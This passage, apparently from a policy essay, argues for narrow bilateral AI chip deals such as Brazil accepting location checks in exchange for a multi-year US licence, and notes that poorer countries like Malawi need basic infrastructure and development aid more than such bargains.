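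The objections are much stronger against a global bargain than against a narrow one. For example, Brazil might accept location checks and a ban on renting chips to prohibited customers. In return, the United States might license a stated number of chips for several years and agree to withdraw the licence only for listed breaches. Each side would know what it was getting and from whom, and Brazil would not have to give up developing AI. The Emirates' arrangement already has some of these features, although part of it is temporary.

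A deal of this kind would not help Malawi, which needs electricity and money more than a licence. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting immediately with low-risk help, such as internet infrastructure and AI tools for development. A donor could provide that without asking for restraint in exchange.
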